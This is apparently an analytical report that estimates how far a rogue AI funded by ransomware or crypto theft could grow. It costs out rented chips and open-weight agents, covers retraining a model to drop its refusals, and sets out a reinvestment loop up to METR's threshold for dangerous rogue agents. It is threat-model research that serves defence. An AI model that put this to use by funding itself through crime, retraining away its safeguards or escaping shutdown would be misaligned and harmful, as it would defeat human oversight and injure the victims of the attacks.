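When an income stays flat and a benchmark grows by a constant factor each year, the income's share of the benchmark halves at regular intervals:

*halving time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)*

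The large cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70% a year. At that rate, a flat income's share of their spending halves about every 16 months. If world AI capital expenditure grows at the same rate, flat ransomware income would fall from 0.1% of it to about 0.02% in three years.

Measuring computing power instead of dollars gives almost the same result. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. A flat budget's purchases grow 1.49-fold, so its share of new computing power also halves in about 16 months. The two results should agree, because multiplying the 1.7-fold annual growth in dollars by 1.49 gives 2.53. Epoch AI has also used a slower rate of improvement in computing power per dollar, about 30% a year, as the historical norm. At that rate, with the same growth in supply, the share would halve in 13 months.

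The share falls much faster when measured against a single frontier company's spending. It halves in under eight months if that spending triples every year, as OpenAI's has, and in six months if it quadruples, as Anthropic's has. Spending can't keep growing this fast once the two companies use most of the world's chips. In one Epoch AI scenario, they use about 80% within five years, so the 16-month halving time is the better guide to the long run.

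These comparisons depend on AI capital expenditure, which may not keep growing. That doubt has become more pressing since AI shares fell in the autumn. If capital expenditure stayed flat, ransom income would stop shrinking relative to it. If it halved, ransom income would double to 0.2% of it. Capital expenditure would have to fall by 90% for ransom income to reach 1% of it, and even then the leading companies would still own the chips they had already bought.

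### What cheaper chips change

Although the share shrank, ransom income would have rented more chips in 2025 than in 2023. In the second half of 2023, H100s rented on contract for $2.65 to $3.30 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis. At the middle of that range, that year's $1.2 billion in ransoms would have rented about 46,000 H100s for a year. By December 2025, the contract price had fallen to between $1.45 and $2. Ransom income had also fallen by about a third, to $820 million, but at the middle of the new price range it would have rented about 54,000 for a year.

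Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million over the same two years. Ransomware income could have paid to rent nearly half as many chips as OpenAI had at the start of that period, but only about 3% as many at the end.

In the future, too, an actor with a steady budget would get a shrinking share of the world's new computing power. If computing power per dollar improved by 49% a year, after four years the actor's money would buy 4.9 times as much each year as at the start. It could run more copies of a model, or a bigger one, and would be more capable in absolute terms. But if the world's yearly additions grew 2.5 times a year, they would be 39 times as large after four years, and the actor's share of them would be an eighth of what it had been.

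How much an actor gains from cheaper chips also depends on whether it buys or rents. Chip performance per dollar has improved fairly steadily, but rental prices follow supply and demand, and they rose in 2026. According to SemiAnalysis, the contract price of an H100 rose to between $2.10 and $2.70 an hour in April, about where it had been two years earlier. At the middle of that range, the $820 million that would have rented 54,000 chips in December would have rented only 39,000, a drop of more than a quarter.

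Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that tokens, the small pieces of text that companies charge for when someone uses a model, became much cheaper during the year while chip rentals became more expensive. He attributes the drop in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A criminal who only wants to use a model, and can get an account, could therefore buy more tokens with the same ransom than a year earlier.

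An AI system that has to run its own copies benefits only partly from falling token prices. It can switch to a more efficient open-weight model, which needs fewer chip-hours for the same task, but it gains nothing from the price war between AI providers because it still has to rent the chips. According to Phillips, providing AI increasingly costs more than customers pay for it. If so, investors are subsidising some of the fall in token prices, and a system running on rented machines would not receive that subsidy.

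## What a budget far below the frontier can do

An AI system with a top ransomware group's income would have about $80 million a year for compute, at most 4% of the cost of the largest final training run of late 2026. It could not train a frontier model, but it could run an existing open-weight model, adapt one to its own purposes, or train a smaller model from scratch. Running a model can cost as little as a few hundred thousand dollars a year, while training a smaller one from scratch would strain the whole budget.

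### The hardware a large open-weight model needs

A model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that was the most capable open-weight model in May. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. A standard server has eight H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so it can hold the model with 140 gigabytes to spare. At $3 per chip-hour, that server costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year.

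DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, has 1.6 trillion weights, according to SemiAnalysis. At half a byte each, the weights take up 800 gigabytes. Holding them requires two H100 servers, which together cost $420,000 a year. Three of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, with 288 gigabytes each, would have just enough memory.

The spare memory limits how many tasks the model can work on at once. For each task, the chips store a record of the text processed so far. In Kimi K2.6 this record takes about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens. An agent working through a large body of code might need a record of 128,000 tokens, which takes about 4.5 gigabytes. The 140 spare gigabytes could hold at most about 30 such records, and fewer in practice because the chips also need working space.

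Running many agents together is also much cheaper per agent. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory. A rack of 72 GB200s, a slightly older chip than the GB300, can read all 500 gigabytes of weights in just under a millisecond. One read can produce a token for a single session or for each of several hundred. In Epoch AI's simplified model, adding sessions raises the rack's total output up to about 870 sessions with 8,000 tokens of context each, or 130 with 25,000. An actor running three agents therefore pays almost as much for hardware as one running thirty.

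Older chips are good enough for a small operation. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* finds that the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, can serve DeepSeek V4 to a few users at a time, at a cost per unit of output competitive with that of some newer chips. With more users, the H200 runs out of fast memory and has to fetch data from slower memory, which causes long delays.

### What an hour of agent work costs

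The AA-AgentPerf benchmark measures how many agents a chip can support. According to Nvidia, it replays recorded coding sessions in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, and the chips must meet set speed targets. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives Nvidia's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro as 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200. Nvidia has a strong incentive to tune its newest system for this test, so an ordinary customer should expect fewer agents per GB300.

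Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6 give a wider range. Epoch calculates that 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips could produce 6 billion tokens a second when each request contains 25,000 tokens of context, but only 500 million when it contains 128,000. If each agent needs 35 tokens a second, a chip can support about 50 agents in the first case and 4 in the second.

The table below converts these figures into hourly costs, using assumed rental prices of $4 an hour for an H200 and $6 for a GB300. The GB300 price is a guess, about 50% above what a B200 would cost when an H100 costs $3.

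| How the agent runs | Agents per chip | Cost per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200s | 1.4 | $2.90 |
| Kimi K2.6 on new chips, 128,000 tokens of context | 4 | $1.50 |
| Kimi K2.6 on new chips, 25,000 tokens of context | 50 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300s, Nvidia's result | 57.5 | $0.10 |

Paying a developer for access to a frontier model costs far more. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that developers would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year if a fifth of the AI chips produced from 2025 through 2027 served paying customers at current prices. The same chips could run 33 million to 171 million frontier agents. Pairing the two low figures gives a price of about $45 per agent-hour, and pairing the two high figures gives about $18.

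One Conti manager paid team members an average of about $1,800 a month, or roughly $10 an hour for a 40-hour week. A frontier agent costs more per hour than one of these employees did, while an open-weight agent costs less than a third as much. An agent can do far more work in an hour than a person, so even the frontier agent may cost less for some tasks.

### How many agents the world's chips could run

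Li and Bye based their estimate of 33 million to 171 million agents on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI processors. Chip companies cannot get enough of this memory, which limits how many chips they can make. Li and Bye used projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many GB300-equivalents companies could produce, then multiplied that number by how many agents each one could run at once. They count one continuously running session of a model, such as those behind the coding tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, as one agent.

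An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee. The frontier agents would therefore work as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has around 100 million knowledge workers.

The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, between 11 and 58 times the number of frontier agents it could run. If the calculation used Nvidia's figure of 57.5 agents per chip, the hardware would amount to about 33 million GB300-equivalents, each running between one and five frontier agents. The frontier range is probably so wide because developers do not publish how much hardware their models need. Epoch AI lists the cost of an agent-hour among the study's inputs.

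These totals are a projection of how many agents three years of chip production could support, not a count of those running today. Li and Bye note that slow data centre construction could delay the use of the chips. The totals also assume that every chip runs agents, although developers use a large part of their computing for research.

Hours of agent work are also a poor measure of what the agents achieve. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. They included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch's capability index. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

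### How many a ransomware income could run

A top ransomware group's income would keep roughly 11,000 open-weight agents running around the clock, under the central assumptions below. This estimate is the number of chips the income could rent all year, multiplied by the number of agents per chip and the share of time the chips do useful work.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
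| Money the AI manages to spend on compute | $20 million | $40 million | $80 million |
| Chip | H200 | GB300 | GB300 |
| Price per chip-hour | $4 | $6 | $5 |
| Chips rented all year | 570 | 760 | 1,830 |
| Agents per chip | 1.4 | 20 | 57.5 |
| Share of time in useful work | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| **Agents running at once** | **about 400** | **about 11,000** | **about 95,000** |

The central column assumes that the AI can spend only half of its $80 million, because an anonymous customer has trouble renting chips on this scale. Twenty agents per chip is a rough midpoint between Epoch AI's figures for long and medium contexts. Under the same assumptions about chips, a conventional operator that spent its full $9 million a year could run about 2,400 agents.

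The choice of chip matters more than any other factor in the table. An actor that can rent only H200s gets about a fourteenth as many agents per chip as in the central case, but pays only a third less. A provider that refuses to rent its newest hardware to unknown customers could therefore hurt a rogue actor more than halving its income would.

If the AI spent its $40 million on frontier models at $18 to $45 an hour, it could run only 100 to 250 agents, and the developers could close its accounts. Whether a frontier agent is more useful than 40 or more open-weight ones depends on the task. It probably isn't for searching a long list of companies for an unpatched server. But if a break-in is too difficult for the open-weight model, running more copies of it may not help much.

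Even the low estimate of 400 agents would work as many hours as 1,700 full-time employees. The Gentlemen, one of the leading gangs of 2026, had a core team of about nine. Qilin claimed 353 attacks in one quarter, and at that rate 11,000 agents could spend about 66,000 hours on each attack. If an attack needed 10,000 hours, which seems generous, the AI would need only about 15% of its agents to earn its income, leaving the rest free for other work. The number of agents therefore probably wouldn't limit its earnings.

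Open-weight models can already do some of the technical work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, attacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model analyzed security patches that had not yet reached users, identified the flaws they fixed, and built working exploits. The median ransom among Coveware's clients in the third quarter of 2026 was $400,000, which after costs would pay for about 300 such exploits.

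An exploit of this kind works only until users install the patch, and to collect a ransom the attacker still has to reach a worthwhile victim, get from one computer to the rest of the network, and persuade the victim to pay. But $1,000 is less than a gang can pay a good access broker for access to a single company, and a gang with an income of a few hundred thousand dollars could afford it many times over.

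### Adapting a model

An open-weight model may refuse to help with crime or be mediocre at it. Because the actor has the weights, it can train the model further on its own examples. The cost of this further training can be roughly estimated from the number of calculations, as it can for a full training run.

Training a large open-weight model on 10 billion tokens of text, equivalent to roughly 75,000 books, would cost around $8,000 in computing. Large open-weight models use only a small part of their weights for each token, assumed here to be 40 billion weights. Training takes about six calculations per token for each weight used, so an H100 running at a quarter of its top speed would need about 2,700 hours.

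Memory is the harder requirement. Training every weight of a trillion-weight model by the usual method takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 16 terabytes, which would fill 200 H100s. Renting those for a week costs about $100,000. The actor could instead freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, which can reduce the hardware needed to a few servers.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed, suits hacking because a program can check whether a break-in worked. It uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training because they spend much of their time generating attempts. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 5% to 20% of their top speed here, compared with 15% to 35% in ordinary training. At 5%, training the same model on 100 billion tokens would cost about $400,000.

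These are prices for one successful run. The actor would also need good examples or realistic practice networks, someone able to diagnose a failed run, and money for several attempts. Even ten attempts at the larger job would cost $4 million, or 5% of a top group's net income. A conventional operator could afford one or two attempts a year.

### Training a new model

The best evidence on the cost of training a model well below the frontier comes from MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their accounts before joining the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu found in the companies' listing documents that MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in the twelve months to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the twelve months to June 2025.

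The companies did not disclose how much of this went to final training runs. Denain and Wu used what is known about each released model to estimate the shares at 22.6% for MiniMax (about $32 million) and 12.3% for Z.ai (about $27 million). MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, or about $17 million, if the models for Hailuo, its video generator, are excluded.

Epoch AI also took the companies' other costs from the documents, for shorter periods:

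| | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first six months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $53 million | $27 million |
| Research computing | $142 million | $183 million |
| Inference computing | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff | $48 million | $72 million |
| Total expenses | $314 million | $312 million |

MiniMax cannot have spent $142 million in nine months and only $141 million in the twelve months that include them, so the two figures must be based on different definitions. If the nine-month figure is right, MiniMax was spending about $190 million a year. Z.ai's spending was rising quickly, and its rate in the first half of 2025 was equivalent to $366 million a year.

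An AI with $80 million a year from ransomware could have paid for the final training runs of either MiniMax or Z.ai more than twice over. It could also have paid for 57% of MiniMax's research computing over twelve months, or 37% of Z.ai's. Ransomware income on this scale is close to a small professional AI developer's budget but far below a frontier developer's. A conventional ransomware operator's $9 million would have covered 6% of MiniMax's research computing, which is too little for a serious attempt at AI development.

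The comparison is too favourable to the criminal in several ways. Denain and Wu priced the final runs at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, while a small customer in late 2026 pays about $3 or more. Z.ai's figure covers only computing bought from other companies, not research on its own hardware. Both companies' totals cover models released by the end of 2025, which are well behind the best open-weight models of late 2026. An actor that spent $30 million reproducing one of those older models would have a worse model than it could download for free.

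Staff are expensive too. At the rates in the table, MiniMax's employees cost $64 million a year and Z.ai's $144 million. They know how to prepare trillions of tokens of data, keep thousands of chips working together and notice early that a run is going wrong. Conti could hire programmers without telling them who they worked for, but a team of experienced AI researchers would be much harder to fool. An AI might do a good part of the research itself, but that would use agent-hours, and its mistakes could waste months of rented computing.

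A developer can reduce the cost of building a model by training it to imitate an existing one. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models, which it could use for this purpose. If imitation lets a company skip experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of its research budget. That share is higher at MiniMax than OpenAI's 9.6%, as expected, but only slightly higher at Z.ai, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. A rogue actor could try to copy a model through stolen accounts, but it would need a great many of them.

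### Depending on other people's models

The best open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese, and they trail the strongest public models by some months. The full gap is wider, because leading developers have stronger models that they have not released. Epoch AI reports that the highest score on its capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. Bogaart and colleagues put the record at 174, held by Claude Fable 5.2. At that rate, a model six months behind would score about 167.

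A rogue actor running an open-weight model gets these improvements for free by downloading each new release. But it depends on a few companies that lose money. MiniMax's expenses were six times its revenue, and Z.ai's were almost twelve times. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do from AI. They also have less hardware. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. With training costs rising 3.5-fold a year, some of these companies may keep the weights of their best models private and charge for access.

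If open-weight releases stopped, the actor would keep the models it already had, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, and its agents would work as well as before. But it would fall another year behind the frontier every year, so an actor that started six months behind would be two and a half years behind after two years. If open-weight models kept appearing but improved half as fast as the frontier, the actor would fall another six months behind each year.

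The actor would probably do best to keep training the last good open-weight model. Under the same assumptions as before, training a model that uses 40 billion weights per token on another 10 trillion tokens would cost about $8 million. If that run took 10% to 20% of the research budget, as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, the whole project would cost $40 million to $80 million. A top group's income could just about support one such project a year, but only if the actor stopped spending on almost everything else and could find enough good data. The project might slow the actor's decline, but the actor would be unlikely to keep up with developers who spend hundreds of times as much.

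### Which tests of growth the budget passes

*Staying in operation* is easily affordable. A $400,000 ransom, after costs, would rent a server to run Kimi K2.6 for about eighteen months. An actor with $1 million, a thousandth of the ransomware trade's yearly income, could keep several such servers running and replace any it lost. Police or a cloud company might still shut the actor down.

An actor with a flat income can also *expand in absolute terms* if it can get newer chips. In Nvidia's test, a GB300 runs 41 times as many agents as an H200. At $6 an hour for the GB300 and $4 for the H200, switching to the newer chip would multiply the agents per dollar by about 27. More efficient models also help. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. An actor stuck with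 old chips and an old model would benefit little from these improvements, and could end up running fewer agents when rental prices rise, as they did in 2026.

An actor whose income stays flat cannot keep its share of world compute, because that would require its income to grow by about 68% a year.

The AI could not afford to train a frontier model, because the final run alone would probably cost at least 25 times its yearly budget. The premise that meaningful growth costs far more than a criminal can spend is therefore correct for frontier training and keeping pace with the world, but wrong for survival and expansion.

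## Whether a criminal income of this kind could grow

A top ransomware group's income would pay for thousands of AI agents. An AI would need only a small share of them to earn that income again, so it could use the rest to extort more victims and spend the money on renting more servers. It could keep growing this way until extra servers brought in less money than they cost.

### The reinvestment loop

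Suppose an AI starts with one server of eight H100s, which costs $175,200 a year at $2.50 per chip-hour. In its first year it collects one ransom of $400,000, the median among Coveware's clients in the third quarter of 2026. If 60% is left after every cost except computing, the remaining $240,000 would rent about 11 chips for the next year. With four ransoms of that size, the AI could rent about 44.

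How fast the AI could grow depends on how much each chip earns relative to its cost, and on how long the AI takes to break in, negotiate, launder the ransom and rent more chips. If chips earn twice what they cost and this cycle takes three months, the number of chips doubles every three months. At that rate, the AI would grow from 8 chips to 5,600 in about two years and four months, slightly longer than the median life of a leading ransomware group.

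Growth slows as the good victims run out. An AI would presumably start with companies that are easy to break into and likely to pay, so later chips would have to work on harder and poorer targets. At some point an extra chip earns less than its rent. An AI that wanted only profit would stop there. One that wanted as many chips as possible could keep adding them, covering the losses with profits from its other chips, until its whole income after costs went on rent. That sets the maximum:

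*N = f × s × M ÷ c*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *M* is the money all victims pay in a year, *s* is the AI's share of it, *f* is the fraction of that share left after costs other than computing, and *c* is the yearly cost of a chip. In 2025 victims paid $820 million by Chainalysis's first count. If the AI took a quarter of that, or $205 million, and had 60% left after other costs, it could spend $123 million on computing. At $21,900 per chip per year, that would pay for about 5,600 chips.

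The true maximum is a little lower, because an actor needs some chips to win its share. Suppose an actor with 500 chips would capture half of the available $205 million and one with 1,000 chips would capture two-thirds, with each further chip adding less. The maximum then falls to about 5,100 chips, all of them needed for extortion. An AI that wanted to free as many chips as possible for other work would use about 1,200 for extortion and have about 2,800 to spare.

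The next table changes one term at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | Chips supported |
|---|---|
| None | 5,600 |
| Market of $2 billion, the high estimate | 13,700 |
| Share of 10%, typical of a leading group today | 2,200 |
| Share of 100% | 22,500 |
| 9% left after costs, as for an operator with affiliates | 840 |
| 80% left after costs, as for an AI doing its own attacks | 7,500 |
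| Chips at $4 an hour | 3,500 |
| Chips at $1.08 an hour, the cost to the owner of a large site | 13,000 |

A quarter of the market is a generous assumption, since ALPHV took at most 19% of the money in FinCEN's data. The 60% figure is more cautious than the central estimate of 80%, to make some allowance for the difficulty an anonymous customer has in spending large sums.

Combining all the most favourable values, with 92% left after costs, gives about 194,000 chips, or an eighth of the Colossus 2 data centre. But these values conflict, because a criminal that took every ransom in the world would have every police force looking for it and could hardly run a large data centre of its own in secret.

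According to a Longterm Wiki summary of METR's work, METR's researchers put the dangerous scale for rogue AI agents above 10,000 H100-equivalents, but disagree about whether agents with the minimum necessary abilities would reach it. Ten thousand chips would cost $219 million a year. To cover that, an actor with a quarter of the ransomware market would need victims to pay $1.46 billion a year in total if it had 60% of its income left after costs, or about $1.1 billion if it had 80% left. The central estimate of the market is $1 billion. One AI that dominated ransomware could therefore come close to the threshold, though no gang has ever dominated the trade to that extent.

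The loop also has to survive long enough to reach its ceiling. According to METR's threat model, authorities would probably find it impractical to locate and shut down hidden clusters run by agents with expert hacking skills.

### The case that victims set the limit

Better AI can speed up the loop without raising the ceiling. To raise the ceiling much, AI would have to increase *M*, the number of attacks multiplied by the share of victims who pay and by the average payment. These three factors can move in opposite directions. In 2025, claimed attacks rose by half but income stayed flat, so gangs were probably not short of victims.

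*Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, argues that criminals already have access to more organisations than they can deal with, so an AI that finds new software flaws would give them access they don't need. When the CL0P group stole data through the MOVEit program, it showed signs of struggling to manage so many victims at once.

According to RUSI, ransomware became a big business in the late 2010s because gangs switched from targeting individuals to targeting organisations, divided the work among specialists, built brands that victims would negotiate with and took payment in cryptocurrency. The software was unremarkable, since much of it resembled banking malware that had been around for almost a decade. RUSI concludes that criminals change their methods when profits fall and otherwise stick with what works.

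The history is convincing, but parts of the argument could also support the opposite conclusion. Ransomware income has been well below its 2023 peak for two years, so by RUSI's own reasoning gangs now have a motive to try something new. CL0P struggled with thousands of victims because it was short of labour, which AI agents could supply cheaply. RUSI accepts that AI might loosen such constraints, though it sees little evidence of gangs using it that way yet.

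More labour would raise income only if victims could be persuaded to pay. About 97.5% of the MOVEit victims didn't pay, and the reasons Coveware gives for such refusals have little to do with negotiating skill. For example, victims can't check that the thieves delete the data. Even a patient AI negotiator would face the same problem.

Attackers who target a rich group can still run out of new victims. Coveware expects the current campaign against American law firms to affect most of the Am Law 100, the country's hundred highest-earning firms, before it ends. Attackers can return to the same firms, and The Record reports that victims who pay are more likely to be attacked again. But a firm that paid for silence and was then attacked again has less reason to pay a second time.

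RUSI thinks AI could make a bigger difference after the break-in. Gangs copy whole databases but lack the time, the knowledge and sometimes the English to find what is valuable in them. A language model can read everything and pick out the documents a victim would most like to keep private, as FulcrumSec's did. AI could also help gangs sell the data. A dark-web marketplace called Leak Bazaar opened for this purpose in March 2026, and gangs have a large backlog of stolen data to offer. When British police broke into LockBit's systems in 2024, they found that the group had kept stolen data even after victims had paid.

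Selling data would add the buyers' money to *M*, so the market would no longer depend only on what victims will pay. It would also make a gang's promises to delete data even less believable, so the gang might collect fewer ransoms. Neither use of AI is widespread so far, according to RUSI.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), the largest study of ordinary cybercriminals, also found that AI had caused little disruption. It drew on more than 100 million posts and messages from criminal forums and chat channels. Skilled offenders mostly used chatbots for routine programming, such as finding errors in code. Beginners got more out of ready-made scripts than out of chatbots. AI had a greater effect in areas that were already highly automated, such as search-engine fraud, social media bots and some romance scams.

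Hughes and colleagues use a model in which every new kind of cybercrime eventually reaches saturation, when competition for resources puts a hard limit on growth. *M* represents this limit in the formula. But they studied the low-level underground and left out organised gangs and states. Their study also predates the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026.

### The case that better attacks bring in more

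The best evidence of what AI can now do comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI and the security company SpecterOps built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it had no weak route deliberately planted for the model to find, so the model had to discover its own way in.

GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI's chief executive said the institute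 had expected the network to hold out much longer.

The test conditions made the attack easier for the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the institute had switched off the public versions' safeguards. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. A criminal would need to get around the safeguards or use an open-weight model of similar ability, and no such model existed at the time.

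*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous cyber skills, also found limits to the model's abilities. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% both on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but it did not break into fully hardened targets. It scored 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Evading detection matters to criminals because a gang has to stay unnoticed for a while to copy a company's data and reach its backups.

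A model cost of $168 per break-in would raise *f* only slightly. If one victim in five pays, an attacker has to break into five companies for each ransom, which would cost $840 in model use, or 0.2% of the median ransom. But access already costs only about 2% of a ransom in the central estimate, so making it free would raise *f* from 80% to about 82%. Attackers would gain more from getting into companies that gangs can't reach at present, because these tend to be large and able to pay a lot.

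*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calls this "target uplift", the ability to attack larger, more valuable and better defended victims. The report (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different kinds of attack, including ransomware. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance of success and the damage done by a successful attack. For one model, human experts estimated how these numbers would change as AI systems got better at two hacking benchmarks. For the other eight, the researchers relied on language models playing the part of experts.

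In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time already increased the expected damage, and systems that could solve every task in the benchmarks increased it considerably more. No single factor explained the increase, as AI helped attackers do more and do it better. The simulated experts estimated the risk as lower than the human experts did, and the disagreement grew as the tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

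The models also measure the damage attacks cause rather than the money gangs receive. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover did more than $2.5 billion of economic harm, according to The Record, three times what all ransomware victims worldwide paid that year. Victims can therefore have far more at stake than they now pay, and an AI able to cause such losses regularly might demand much larger ransoms, though victims would still have to believe that paying would end the trouble.

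For the market to grow tenfold, to $8.2 billion, far more victims would have to pay, or each would have to pay far more. If 28% of the nearly 8,000 organisations named on leak sites in 2025 paid, about 2,200 paid an average of roughly $370,000 each. At the same average, a tenfold larger market would need 22,000 payers, almost three times the number of all named victims in 2025. Alternatively, the same 2,200 would have to pay an average of $3.7 million each, twice the average Coveware recorded in the exceptional second quarter of 2026. Doubling or tripling the market looks possible over several years, and would raise the ceiling in the example to between 11,000 and 17,000 chips.

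### What changed in autumn 2026, and what defenders can do

Criminals have only recently started to use AI agents on a noticeable scale. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in late September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but there had been no comparable rise in attacks. Little had changed by the start of November. By 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was describing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

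The attackers mostly use agent software that security professionals wrote to test their clients' defences. They connect it to a cheap open-weight model or to model access bought from illegal resellers. The most common of these programs, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agents exploit no new weaknesses, but they work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run in large numbers.

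More attacks do not necessarily mean more ransoms, as 2025 showed. Most payments from the autumn attacks will appear in figures for the fourth quarter or later, so nobody yet knows whether the rise in attacks has increased criminals' income.

Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws before attackers do, and software makers already do. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in one update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run on, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month.

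Until users install a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes, as the open-weight model GLM 5.3 did with Firefox. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because defensive systems that act on their own are not yet reliable enough. An unreliable agent is less of a problem for an attacker, who can let it try a thousand things and accept that most will fail, than for a hospital, which can't let it experiment with its network that way.

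The NCSC nevertheless says that ordinary good practice would stop nearly all the attacks it has seen. The attacks are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, though future tools may be stealthier. Defenders can shrink the market without stopping every break-in. A company that restores its systems from backups in two days has little reason to buy a decryption key, even if the attack was sophisticated. If AI makes attacks cheaper but also makes recovery easier, *M* could fall even while the number of attacks rises.

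### Moving to larger crimes

An AI with good hacking and language skills could earn money from other crimes as well as ransomware. Its ceiling would then be the sum of *f × s × M* across those crimes, including ransomware, divided by the cost of a chip. Some of the other markets are much larger than ransomware.

However, criminals can buy chips only with income, the money they take from victims and keep, and most of the very large figures in this area don't measure that. Murray and colleagues cite estimates that cybercrime does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, which includes lost business and the cost of repairs. Criminals laundered $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, but that figure measures money passing through launderers' hands, and much of it comes from crimes that have nothing to do with computers.

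North Korea's hackers, who work for its government, have the largest criminal income that can clearly be attributed to one group. They stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency from exchanges and other services in 2025, according to Chainalysis' *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026). That is more than twice the income of the whole ransomware trade.

North Korea's income from cryptocurrency theft is very uneven. In the first half of 2026 it was only $643 million, most of it from two attacks in April, according to the Thai news site RYT9's *แฮกเกอร์เกาหลีเหนือโกยเงิน 643 ล้านดอลลาร์จากการขโมยคริปโทฯ ครึ่งปีแรก*. Then on 29 October thieves took $6.4 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) calls it the largest cryptocurrency hack in history and links it to North Korea. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in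 Crypto* puts the country's total for 2026 at $7.4 billion. On these figures, the Binance theft accounts for half of everything North Korea has stolen since 2017.

Theft, unlike extortion, doesn't require the victim to agree to anything, so the limit in the formula is how much money a thief can reach. One actor can also take nearly all the money stolen. Suspected North Korean attacks made up almost 89% of the value stolen in cryptocurrency hacks in 2026 up to late October, compared with 15% in 2021, and the average theft grew from about $51 million to $186 million. 品傳媒's *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026), a Taiwanese report, cites Chainalysis for these figures.

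Keeping the money is harder. Chainalysis published its findings within hours of the theft, and by then about $2.8 billion of the money stolen from Binance was already frozen. Investigators watched the thieves make thousands of automated transactions and mix the money with funds stolen earlier from another exchange, Bitget. This strengthened the case against North Korea.

That leaves $3.6 billion. If 60% of it survived laundering, the thieves would have about $2.2 billion, enough to rent 99,000 H100s for a year. It would also cover the low estimate of $2 billion for the largest final training run of late 2026. A criminal income can therefore briefly match the dollar price of a frontier training run, but the buyer would still need to find someone willing to rent out more than 200,000 linked chips in exchange for some of the most closely watched coins in the world. The final run also costs only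 about a tenth of what a developer spends on research computing.

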